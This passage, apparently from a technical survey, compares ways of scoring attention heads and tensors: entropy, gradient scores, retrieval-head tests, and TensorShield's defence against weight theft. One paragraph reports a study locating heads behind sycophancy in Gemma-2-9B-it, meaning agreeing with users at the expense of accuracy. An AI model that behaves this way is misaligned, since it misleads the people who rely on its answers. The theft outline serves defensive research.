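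### Integrating over the attention weights

The gradient in I_h comes from a single point, the intact model, so it has the weakness that integrated gradients was designed to avoid. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves. Let A hold the attention weights of all the heads in one layer, let A_h be the part that belongs to head h, and let F be the model's probability for the correct answer. Then

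Attr_h = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The path starts with every weight in the layer at zero, a state that the softmax can never produce, and ends at the actual weights. Hao and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. The result is one score for each pair of positions, and a head's importance is its largest score, averaged over texts.

This score is similar to I_h. A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the products gives the same number as multiplying the output by its gradient. The new score differs from I_h in that it uses a probability instead of the loss, averages the gradient along a path, and keeps the largest entry instead of the sum.

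Hao and colleagues scored BERT's heads on 200 examples from each of four tasks. Their ranking worked much better for pruning than ranking heads by how much accuracy changed when each was removed alone, which supports the earlier result about removal effects. It worked about as well as I_h. The two differed most clearly on MNLI, a task with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy was about 60% with their ranking and about 40% with I_h. Guessing gives about 33%, so neither pruned model was very useful.

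They also found that the ranking depends on the task. Head scores correlated strongly among three tasks that compare two sentences, but the heads that mattered for judging sentiment differed from those that mattered for two of these tasks. Michel and colleagues had found that the effects of removing heads correlated above 0.5 between two datasets for the same task, so a calibration set seems to transfer more easily between kinds of text than between tasks.

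### Attention entropy

Attention entropy is a cheaper score, because it needs only the attention weights and no gradients. For a head with weights α_ij on a text of n tokens, it is

H_h = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

averaged over texts. It is zero if the head always gives all its attention to one position, and log n if it spreads its attention evenly. Dividing by log n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With four positions, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a normalised entropy of 0.12, and equal weights give 1.

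Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* that it matters whether a head's entropy is computed before or after averaging across inputs. If a head attends only to the first position in one text and only to the second in another, its entropy is zero for each text. Averaging the weights first gives ½ for each position, which makes the head wrongly appear to spread its attention.

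Like confidence, entropy measures how focused a head is, and people who use it usually assume that focused heads matter more. *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on BERT by pruning the most focused heads first. The table gives the average score over eight language tasks. The unpruned models averaged 86.80.

| Heads pruned | Random order | Most focused first | Lowest I_h first | Lowest combined score first |
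|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

At 30% and 50%, pruning focused heads first was worse than pruning at random, so focused heads mattered more than average in these models. The table doesn't include the opposite order, pruning the most diffuse heads first, so it can't show how good entropy is as a pruning score.

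The combined score is a weighted mix of I_h and focus. Choi and colleagues argue that I_h alone is insufficient because it depends only on a head's output and gradient, so two heads with very different attention patterns can have the same score. This may not be a fault for pruning, since removing a head removes only its output. The mix beat I_h by 0.7 points at 30% pruning and 1.9 points at 50%. But Choi and colleagues tuned the weighting separately for each task and pruning level. Because the tuning could make the weight on focus as small as needed, the mix was unlikely to do worse than I_h.

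In large language models, a highly focused head can be unimportant. The most focused heads are often those that give nearly all their attention to the first token, called the attention sink. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by its average attention to that token, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a high sink score almost never changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, except for some heads in Llama's early layers. These heads have very low entropy because they perform no useful function. Voita and colleagues excluded the end-of-sentence token from their confidence score, but plain entropy has no such correction. A low sink score doesn't prove that a head is important, since removing low-scoring heads often didn't reduce accuracy, though it sometimes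 did.

Two equally focused heads can differ in importance. Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others and has three heads in each layer of the kind they examined. On a made-up task, y = ab + c, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had a normalised entropy of 0.22. Removing head 2 from that layer changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other two heads from any layer. Removing head 0 from the first layer barely changed the prediction. The same contrast appeared on a second task with 50 input columns.

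Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary for a head to matter but not sufficient. Their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient. On the 50-column task, head 1 spread its attention widely, with an entropy above 0.6 at every layer where they report it, but removing it from layer 17 still had about half the largest effect of removing head 2. Activation patching would also have missed the contrast between the heads on the first task, where the best results for the three heads were nearly equal, at 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations.

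Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a more extreme mismatch in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it either a neutral persona or one of three agreeable ones and compared the attention of 96 heads. Head 12 in layer 26 was the natural first candidate for the head behind the behaviour, because its attention shifted the most under all three agreeable personas, but removing it barely changed the output. Jain and colleagues infer that the shift results from something the model has already computed by that layer.

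They also report the reverse case. None of their six descriptive measures, including entropy, singled out head 7 in layer 30, and they found it only through ablation. Setting the head's output to zero disrupted the model 13 to 23 times as much as replacing it with an average output. They interpret this as a sign that the head carries information specific to sycophancy, but if an average works so well as a substitute, the head's output probably varies little in any way that matters. Their better evidence is that removing the head disrupted the output 2.34 times as much under one agreeable persona as under the other two.

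### Stale scores and recomputation

Jain and colleagues also removed heads in pairs and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. For heads 10 and 11 in layer 22, the separate effects added up to 0.019, but removing both had an effect of only 0.004. For heads 3 and 9 in the same layer, the separate effects added up to 0.018, but the joint effect was 0.032. So a score measured on the intact model can be too high or too low after just one other head is removed. Such scores are called stale, and the obvious remedy is to recompute them after each removal, as Molchanov and colleagues did with feature maps.

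Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, do this with a new gradient score. They take the gradient of the size of the model's output with respect to the head's query, key and value matrices, and multiply the average lengths of the three gradients:

S_h = E‖∇W_Q‖ × E‖∇W_K‖ × E‖∇W_V‖

The algorithm removes the head with the lowest S_h, recomputes all the scores on the smaller model, and repeats.

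On a financial sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08% when pruning left about 20% of its heads (27 of 144, as calculated from the published parameter counts). The whole model shrank by only 22.5%, because most of its weights are outside the attention heads. RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, fell from 87.80% to 86.40% on tweets with 139 of 384 heads left, by the same calculation. Greedy-Gnorm preserved accuracy better than attention entropy on all four models that Guo and Sheridan tried.

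The comparison can't show why the results differ, because Greedy-Gnorm departs from the baseline in two ways. It uses a gradient instead of entropy, and it recomputes its scores instead of computing them once.

| Score | Computed once | Recomputed after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient lengths | not tested | Greedy-Gnorm |
| Attention entropy | the baseline | not tested |

The other baselines don't show whether the scores need to be recomputed. Random pruning has no scores to recompute. Accuracy collapsed when the heads with the highest S_h were removed first, which shows that the score is informative but not that it needs updating. Guo and Sheridan also show that removing one head changes the gradients in other layers. This makes it plausible that recomputing the scores helps, but gradients can change without changing the order of the heads. They also left out I_h, the best-known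 gradient score for heads.

Other experiments suggest that the gradient accounts for a good part of the gain. Choi and colleagues found that I_h, computed once, beat random pruning by almost 5 points at 30% pruning and almost 10 points at 50%. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) also tested I_h without recomputing it during pruning, using a 48-head transformer on 40 tabular datasets and comparing accuracy after 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads were removed. Removing the heads with the lowest I_h first gave the best accuracy in 116 of the 160 comparisons, removing heads in random order did so in 33, and removing those with the highest I_h first did so in 11.

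Recomputing the scores may still matter when many heads are pruned. Choi and colleagues saw accuracy drop suddenly past a certain point when they pruned by I_h, and attributed the drop to the loss of heads that focus on decisive words. Outdated scores would produce the same pattern, but the researchers didn't test for this.

It is unclear whether the original I_h experiment belongs with the one-time or the iterative methods in the table. Guo and Sheridan list Michel and colleagues among the methods that score heads once. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes their procedure as iterative and contrasts it with its own one-time use of I_h. Michel and colleagues write that they sort the heads and remove them step by step, but they don't make clear whether they sort them again.

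The new score, S_h, is also open to doubt because it measures sensitivity to small changes in the weights, not the size of a head's contribution. The gradients for queries and keys pass through the softmax, where the slope of an attention weight α with respect to its own input is α(1 − α). That slope is 0.25 for an attention weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one of 0.99. A head that gives almost all its attention to one position will therefore tend to have a low S_h, whether it is an idle sink head or one of the confident heads that Voita and colleagues found to be important. Guo and Sheridan don't report whether this happened in their models.

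The choice of score affects which heads are pruned. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* compared two scores, I_h and one based on variance, by using each to select 36 heads, a quarter of the total, for removal in models from three separate training runs. The two selections shared 19 to 21 heads (a Jaccard index of about 0.36 to 0.41), compared with about 9 expected by chance.

Recomputing also means that ranking all of BERT's heads with Greedy-Gnorm takes 144 rounds of gradient calculations instead of one. Running the same algorithm with S_h computed only once would show how much the other 143 rounds contribute.

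## Finding the heads that retrieve information from long texts

Confidence and entropy measure how focused a head's attention is, whatever it focuses on. A more specific score measures whether a head attends to the word that the model is about to copy from a long text. This score is the strongest evidence for ranking heads by attention weights, because disabling the top-scoring heads usually destroys the model's ability to find information, while disabling random heads usually doesn't.

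### The needle test and the retrieval score

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on a sunny day.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for heads that copy. For each token of the model's answer, they found the position where each head's attention weight was highest. A head gets credit if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set of tokens for which head h gets credit, then

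retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Suppose that the needle is just "a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and that a head behaves like this:

| Token the model writes | Position with the head's highest attention | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| a | "a" in the needle | yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | first token of the whole text | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
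| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | no |

The head's score is 3/5 = 0.6. It gets no credit for "Park" because its highest weight was on the wrong token in the needle. Only the highest weight counts, so a head that always gives the right token its second-highest weight scores zero.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Some heads copied the whole needle, while others copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

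The scores changed little with further training. Their Pearson correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and versions adapted for chat or longer texts. Between model families it was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different training recipes. But there is no reason to expect the twelfth head of a layer in one family to correspond to the twelfth head in another, so the low correlation is weak evidence for their explanation.

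To test whether the top-scored heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked (ablated) increasing numbers of them and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. At first the models missed only part of the needle, for example retrieving the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, they made up fluent but wrong answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

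Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. When Mistral-7B answered questions about recent news articles, masking these heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On knowledge and mathematics questions, masking retrieval heads hurt the model when it wrote out its reasoning but had little effect when it answered directly, probably because step-by-step reasoning depends on information from the question and earlier steps.

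### Learning which heads need the whole text

Retrieval heads also have practical uses. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) aims to improve them through training, and *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses them to save memory. A model that generates text stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3-8B and a million tokens, this store (the KV cache) takes at least 137 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold. A head that needs only the first few tokens and the most recent ones can use a small cache of fixed size.

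Xiao and colleagues therefore define a retrieval head as one that substantially changes the model's output when it can no longer see the middle of the text. They give each head a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention to first and recent tokens only)

All the gates start at 1, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Training then adjusts the gates to minimise

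average of Σ (H_full − H_mixed)² + 0.05 × Σ |α|

where H_full is the model's last hidden state with full attention and H_mixed is the same state with the gates in place. The second term pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if closing it would change the output. After 2,000 training steps, the heads with the highest gates keep full attention and the others get the small cache.

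The method uses gates like those of Voita and colleagues, but closing a gate restricts a head instead of removing it. So a head that attends to the previous word could be essential in their ranking but last in this one.

Ordinary text gives little information about which heads need distant tokens, because a model can predict most words from the ones nearby. Xiao and colleagues instead hid ten random 32-word passkeys in long texts and measured the change in output only where the model had to repeat them. This identified retrieval heads better than training the gates on ordinary text.

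Xiao and colleagues repeat the usual objections to attention weights and add that attention patterns vary between layers and heads. On Mistral-7B, they compared learned gates with attention profiling, which classifies heads by their attention patterns. The model had to find an eight-word passkey in a text of 30,000 words. Both methods used the same synthetic examples, but learned gates gave significantly better accuracy.

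That is good evidence for the gates, but the profiling methods came from two cache-compression systems, FastGen and RazorAttention, so the experiment doesn't show that gates beat Wu and colleagues' retrieval score. The experiment also favours the gates because they were optimised for the same restriction as the test, and for nearly the same task.

With full attention for 25% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the needle test was comparable to that of the full models, and memory use fell by factors of up to 2.55 and 1.67. These percentages of heads are far above the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found. Part of the gap in Llama-3-8B arises because four attention heads share each set of keys and values, and the full set must be kept if any of the four needs it. Sharing doesn't explain the whole gap, because if 5% of heads were retrieval heads and were placed at random,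 only 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the groups would contain one, and Llama-2-7B has no such sharing. Either many heads with low retrieval scores also use distant tokens, or the higher percentages include a large safety margin.

### Different scores find different heads

Two attention-based scores can identify different heads as retrieval heads. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared a quick score with a stricter one. The quick score checks whether a head's highest attention falls anywhere on the needle when the model is about to answer. The stricter score measures attention from each token of a supplied correct answer back to the needle. On OLMo-2-7B, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.54.

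The lists of top heads had a Jaccard index of 0.47 on OLMo and 0.22 on Qwen2.5-7B. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.22 share about 36% of their heads. Bayram gives no rank correlation for Qwen because 86% of its heads scored exactly zero, which leaves most of the ranking tied.

Other researchers changed the definition more deliberately. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that copying is too narrow, because a model may need to find a passage and then paraphrase it or reason about it. Their query-focused score is the average share of attention that the tokens of the question give to the relevant passage:

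Q_h = (1/|q|) Σ_(i in question) Σ_(j in relevant passage) α_ij

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, object that a head can score well on this measure and still attend more to an irrelevant passage. If s⁺ is a head's attention to the relevant document and s₁, s₂, … its attention to the others, their contrastive score is

C_h = exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/t)]

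where t controls how sharply the score separates the documents. Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.50 to a distractor, while head B gives 0.20 and 0.05. The query-focused score ranks A first. With t = 0.1, the contrastive scores are 0.12 for A and 0.82 for B, so the order reverses.

Tran and colleagues list the top eight heads under each definition. The overlaps are small:

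| Heads in common among the top eight | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Needle test and query-focused | 1 | 1 |
| Needle test and contrastive | 0 | 2 |
| Query-focused and contrastive | 3 | 2 |

The longer lists match more closely. In Llama, the needle-test and contrastive lists share 16 of their top 32 heads and 30 of their top 64, compared with about 1 and 4 expected by chance among 1,024 heads. So the scores select much the same broad group of heads but differ in which ones they rank highest.

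Sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement, because each score is fairly repeatable. Contrastive lists from two independent samples of 1,000 questions shared 7.3 of 8 heads on average. The eighth and ninth heads had nearly equal scores, so a new sample typically swapped only one head. For the query-focused score, lists from separate samples of 128 questions shared at least 50 of the top 64 heads. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2025) also reports high overlap between the retrieval heads that models learn from synthetic data and from real data.

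Zhang and colleagues changed both the score and the examples. To separate the two effects, they also tested the new score on the old needle examples. They used 16 heads from Llama-3.1-8B to rank search results by the attention each document received, and measured the quality of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 100. The original retrieval heads reached 43.4. Heads chosen with the query-focused score reached 46.8 using needle examples and 47.5 using real questions, so most of the gain came from the new score.

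On a similar sorting task in Llama, Tran and colleagues' eight contrastive heads scored 52.1, compared with 51.3 for the query-focused heads, 50.0 for the needle-test heads and 50.2 for all the heads together. These experiments don't test whether the model itself depends on the heads, which would require an intervention.

### What masking can and cannot confirm

When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage, even though Wu and colleagues' score for ranking those heads comes from the needle test itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 query-focused heads also did more damage than masking 16 original retrieval heads, but the difference was smaller with 32.

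One possible explanation is that much of the retrieval happens before the model writes anything. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read both text and images. They found that masking heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered did much more damage than masking them only during the answer. Wu and colleagues' score is based only on what heads do during the answer, while the query-focused score measures attention from the question.

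A successful masking test shows that the chosen heads matter as a group, but other groups may matter just as much. Suppose that five heads, A to E, can retrieve information and that the model succeeds if at least three of them work. Retrieval fails when one team masks A, B and C, and also when another masks C, D and E. Each team also masks three random heads from elsewhere in the model and sees no effect. Both teams have found heads that matter, but neither list is complete or unique, and the two lists share only C, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.2. Adding a useless head F to the first team's list would not have changed its result. If that team had masked only A and B, retrieval would still have worked, and the team would have wrongly concluded that those heads don't matter.

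Consistent with this, Bayram found that masking the 87 heads the quick score identified in OLMo lowered needle accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen, masking 58 heads identified the same way lowered accuracy only to 0.58, so the remaining heads could still retrieve more than half of the needles.

Bayram also tried a milder intervention, which disabled only the parts of a head's queries and keys that track long distances. Doing this to the heads in the top half of each list in Qwen lowered accuracy by 0.925 for the quick score and 1.00 for the stricter one. The two groups of heads overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.14, so neither is the unique set behind retrieval.

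In Mistral-7B, the quick score missed important heads. Applying the same intervention to the heads it chose lowered accuracy by only 0.205, while applying it to supposedly unimportant heads in the same layers caused a larger drop, to 0.585. When the stricter score was used to choose the heads, the intervention reduced accuracy to zero, and intervening on the comparison heads had no effect.

The effect of this intervention also depends on the number of heads. In Mistral, applying it to the quick score's top 30 of 97 heads lowered accuracy by 0.005. Applying it to 60 heads lowered accuracy by 0.225, and applying it to all 97 lowered accuracy by 0.69. In OLMo, disabling a few dimensions of one head at a time did not change accuracy for any of the top 30 heads, so redundancy hides the effects of individual heads here, as it did in pruning.

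Li and colleagues found similar redundancy across text lengths. The heads they selected with texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens overlapped by only 60% to 76%, depending on the task. Yet masking the 8,000-token heads lowered accuracy on the longest texts to 0.0% for images and 9.1% for text, and masking the 128,000-token heads lowered accuracy on short texts to 0.0% for both images and text.

Random heads are also a weak comparison because most heads in a model do no retrieval, and masking random heads can also do harm. On questions about long documents, masking the retrieval heads lowered the score of Li and colleagues' model from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads lowered it to 32.2%. In their needle tests, they therefore also masked random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, which is a fairer comparison. This also did less damage than masking the retrieval heads.

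Testing whether a list of retrieval heads is complete requires disabling the heads that are not on it. DuoAttention comes close to this by cutting off all the other heads from the middle of the text. Its lists are large enough to preserve retrieval on Xiao and colleagues' tests. Masking the heads on Wu and colleagues' much shorter lists breaks retrieval, but that doesn't show that those heads alone can sustain it.

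### HydraHead: choosing heads by intervention

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses head rankings to redesign a model. It keeps full attention in a quarter of the heads of Qwen3-1.7B and converts the rest to linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Linear attention needs less compute on long texts but is worse at recalling exact details, so it matters which heads keep full attention.

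They reject attention patterns as the basis for this choice, because these don't show whether the model depends on a head, and use activation patching instead. For a prompt x with one hidden number and a copy x′ with a different number, let m be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the replacement. The importance of head h is

I_h = [m(x) − m(x with head h's output from x′)] / [m(x) − m(x′)]

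If m is 10 on the original prompt, −10 on the copy and 9 after patching one head, that head's importance is 1/20 = 0.05. During the test, Tan and colleagues hold the outputs of later attention heads fixed so that backup heads can't compensate. They also trace which earlier heads feed into the important ones and combine the result with a second ranking for general ability.

Only 29 of the 448 heads had an average retrieval importance of at least 0.01, and 407 were below 0.005. Disabling the top few heads made needle accuracy collapse, while disabling random heads lowered it far less.

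The ranking needed few examples. A ranking from six samples had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with one from 32 samples. But Tan and colleagues warn that the set of top heads is more stable than their exact order, which changes with the length of the text. They link this instability to redundancy among the heads.

Numerical precision may add to the noise. Tan and colleagues computed the scores with 16-bit numbers, which represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of about 0.016. In the example above, one such step in a logit would change a head's importance by about 0.0008, which is small compared with the threshold of 0.01 but could reorder heads whose scores are close to zero. Bayram compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of OLMo. They shared 86 of 91 retrieval heads, and the Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.90 for scores based on the highest attention weight and 0.99 for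 total attention to the needle. A score that counts only the highest weight is more sensitive to rounding because a small error can change which of two nearly equal weights is higher.

The noise among low-ranked heads matters for HydraHead because the method keeps full attention in a quarter of the 448 heads, or 112, and only 29 are above the threshold. By Tan and colleagues' own count, most of the 112 must therefore have little measured effect on retrieval, although they write that every full-attention place goes to a head that demonstrably carries retrieval information.

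Their selection still worked well. The table shows how accurately the retrained models found a single needle, averaged over two text lengths within the original model's 32,000-token limit and three beyond it.

| How the full-attention heads were chosen | Up to 32,000 tokens | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At random across the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| At random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
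| By importance within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| By importance across the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

On the longest texts, choosing the most important heads within each layer worked no better than choosing heads at random within each layer. Ranking helped only when it also determined how many heads to keep in each layer. Comparing the best model with one that has the same number of heads per layer, chosen at random, would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right heads and how much from choosing the right layers. Tan and colleagues did not test any selection rules that use attention weights, so we also don't know whether the retrieval score, which takes less compute, would have done as well.

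## Choosing which tensors to shield from model theft

HydraHead scored heads to find the ones that a model needs. These may not be the parts that an engineer has to shield to keep the model secret, because a thief can retrain some parts with little compute and download others.

Theft is a risk because many companies now run their models on customers' devices. This keeps the customer's data private and avoids network delays, but anyone who controls the device can copy the weights from its memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works and finds that about half of the proposed defences deal with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

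Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of memory that even the phone's operating system can't read. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a phone's TEE holds only megabytes, so a full language model can't fit. It is also slow, because it usually can't use the graphics processor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *TEESlice* that running a whole model inside a TEE can slow it by up to 50 times. Engineers therefore try to shield only the tensors that matter most.

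A thief can usually start from a public model, because companies often build a private model by training a public one further, and the thief can download the same one. The thief copies the exposed tensors from the device, uses the public model's weights in place of the shielded ones, and briefly trains the result on the private model's answers to recover some of the lost performance. Shielding a tensor therefore amounts to ablating it in the thief's copy, which the thief then retrains.

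The usual measure of protection is the accuracy of the stolen copy. Even with every tensor shielded, the thief can still ask the model questions and learn from the answers, so the copy's accuracy under full shielding is the lowest that shielding can achieve. For example, if the private model is right 90% of the time, a thief's copy might reach 60% against full shielding and 85% if the engineer shields the wrong tensors.

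Early systems chose tensors by simple rules, such as the first layers, the last layers or the largest weights. Li and colleagues tested one rule of each of five kinds against an attacker who had the public model from which the protected model was derived. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, compared with 4.57 times with no shielding. The best setting for each rule also varied between models and datasets, so finding it took an extensive search.

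### A score from on-device training

In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed rules with a ranking. They built on experiments showing that resetting some individual parts of a network had little effect, and on a score that Huang, Yang and Gao (2023) had designed for another purpose in *ElasticTrainer*.

Huang and colleagues wanted to speed up training on small devices by updating only some of the tensors. The natural way to judge an update is to undo it and see how much the loss rises again. ResNet50, an image classifier, has over 23 million weights, so undoing each update separately would take too long. They used the gradient instead:

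L(w + Δw) − L(w) ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) × Δwᵢ

Here L is the training loss and Δwᵢ is the latest change to weight i. A tensor's score is this sum over its own weights. The sum is negative when the update lowered the loss, so a ranking needs the opposite sign. The score is the same first-order estimate of removal as before, applied to a recent change in the weights instead of an activation.

Huang and colleagues choose the tensors that give the highest total score within a time budget, and they report up to 3.5 times the speedup of earlier methods. They recompute the scores regularly because they found that the scores drift during training. The cosine similarity between two sets of scores, which is 1 if they are proportional, fell to about 0.8 after three passes over the data.

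Sun and colleagues raise two objections to using this score against theft. The first is that it favours large tensors. In plain gradient descent, each update is the gradient times −η, where η is the learning rate, so the score's magnitude is η × Σ(gradient²), which grows with the number of weights. Suppose tensor A has 1,000 weights with gradients of 0.1, and tensor B has 100,000 weights with gradients of 0.02. The sums of squares are 10 and 40, so B ranks first. Averaging the squares instead gives 0.01 and 0.0004, which puts A first.

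Their second objection is that a tensor can lower the loss a lot and still be nearly useless to a thief if the public ancestor already has a tensor that does the same job. They call a tensor critical if an outsider can't easily relearn it or download an equivalent. This is close to the fourth meaning of "matters", being hard to replace or relearn.

Their score for tensor k, which has n weights, answers both objections:

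criticality of k = [(1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) × Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(M_private, M_public)]

The first factor is ElasticTrainer's score divided by the number of weights. Sun and colleagues call the second factor attention transition. M_private and M_public are heatmaps showing which parts of an image each model relies on, and cos is their cosine similarity.

### Grad-CAM and attention transition

"Attention" here refers to heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed to show which regions of an image support a given label. Sun and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers, which have no attention heads.

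A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the score for label c with respect to every value in feature map A_k, and averages it over the Z positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y_c/∂A_k,ᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero:

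heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose one filter responds to a cat's ears with a value of 2 and has an average gradient of 0.5 for "cat". Another responds to the grass with a value of 3 and has an average gradient of −0.2. The heatmap uses gradient times activation, with the gradient averaged over the image, and sets negative values to zero. It is therefore 1.0 at the ears and zero at the grass, where the product is −0.6.

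Because the heatmaps contain no negative values, their cosine similarity is always between 0 and 1. Attention transition can therefore lower a score but never raise it. Three made-up tensors show how it changes a ranking:

| Tensor | First factor | Similarity of heatmaps | Attention transition | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
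| C | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Tensor A did the most to lower the loss but ranks last, because its heatmap is nearly the same as the public ancestor's. The same thing happened to the first convolution in one of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested. A convolution in the third stage kept its high rank because its heatmaps differed from the ancestor's.

The heatmaps are an imperfect measure of what a tensor has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM mainly for the last convolutional layer, and found that its heatmaps distinguish labels much less well in earlier layers. The first convolution may have similar heatmaps in both models partly because Grad-CAM works poorly there. But early layers tend to learn general features such as edges and colours, so the low rank could still be right.

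A tensor's heatmap also reflects other tensors, because the feature maps depend on all the earlier tensors and the gradients on all the later ones. Further training could therefore change the heatmap at a tensor whose own weights stayed the same. Grad-CAM needs a label to explain, and the public ancestor may not have the private model's labels. The TensorShield formula doesn't specify which label to use in that case.

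Even a perfect measure of difference would not show how hard a tensor is to relearn, because a tensor might change a lot during private training and still be easy for a thief to retrain from a few hundred examples. Sun and colleagues address this with the average in the first factor, on the grounds that wide networks learn nearly the same decision boundaries in every training run. That finding concerns whole networks, so it only weakly supports a claim about single tensors.

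### The cut-off

Sun and colleagues simulate a theft to decide how many tensors to shield, since a ranking doesn't determine the number. They shield the top k tensors, train a copy as a thief would, and accept the set if the copy is at most one percentage point more accurate than one trained under full shielding. They then reduce the shielded share of each layer as far as the one-point limit allows.

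A simulation normally trains the copy for 100 passes over the thief's data. Sun and colleagues found that the copy's initial loss, and how fast it falls, predict the final result well enough to stop training early. Stopping early cut the average to 10.9 passes.

As in pruning, the ranking makes the search feasible. ResNet18, the smaller relative of ResNet50, has 21 tensors (20 convolutions and a final classifier), so there are about 2.1 million possible subsets. The ranking reduces these to 21.

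The simulation, rather than the ranking, provides the security. Any ranking would eventually meet the limit, because shielding every tensor meets it by definition. A poor ranking wastes protected memory but doesn't make the model easier to steal by the simulated method. So the experiments comparing rankings measure how much protected memory each score needs to reach about the same level of protection.

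### Results on four image classifiers

Sun and colleagues tested ResNet18, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and VGG16 on four image datasets. They used one theft method, Knockoff Nets, both to set the cut-off and to test the result. Their two test devices had 64 MB and 32 MB of protected memory. ResNet50, a modest classifier, needs over 90 MB at four bytes per weight, so it didn't fit in either device's protected memory.

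With the same limit on the thief's accuracy, TensorShield shielded 87.82% fewer parameters on average than a ranking by integrated gradients, and 70.32% fewer than ElasticTrainer's ranking. As shares of the whole model, the differences were 50.60 and 17.62 percentage points. Together these figures imply roughly the following:

| Ranking | Approximate share of parameters shielded |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 58% |
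| ElasticTrainer | 25% |
| TensorShield | 7% |

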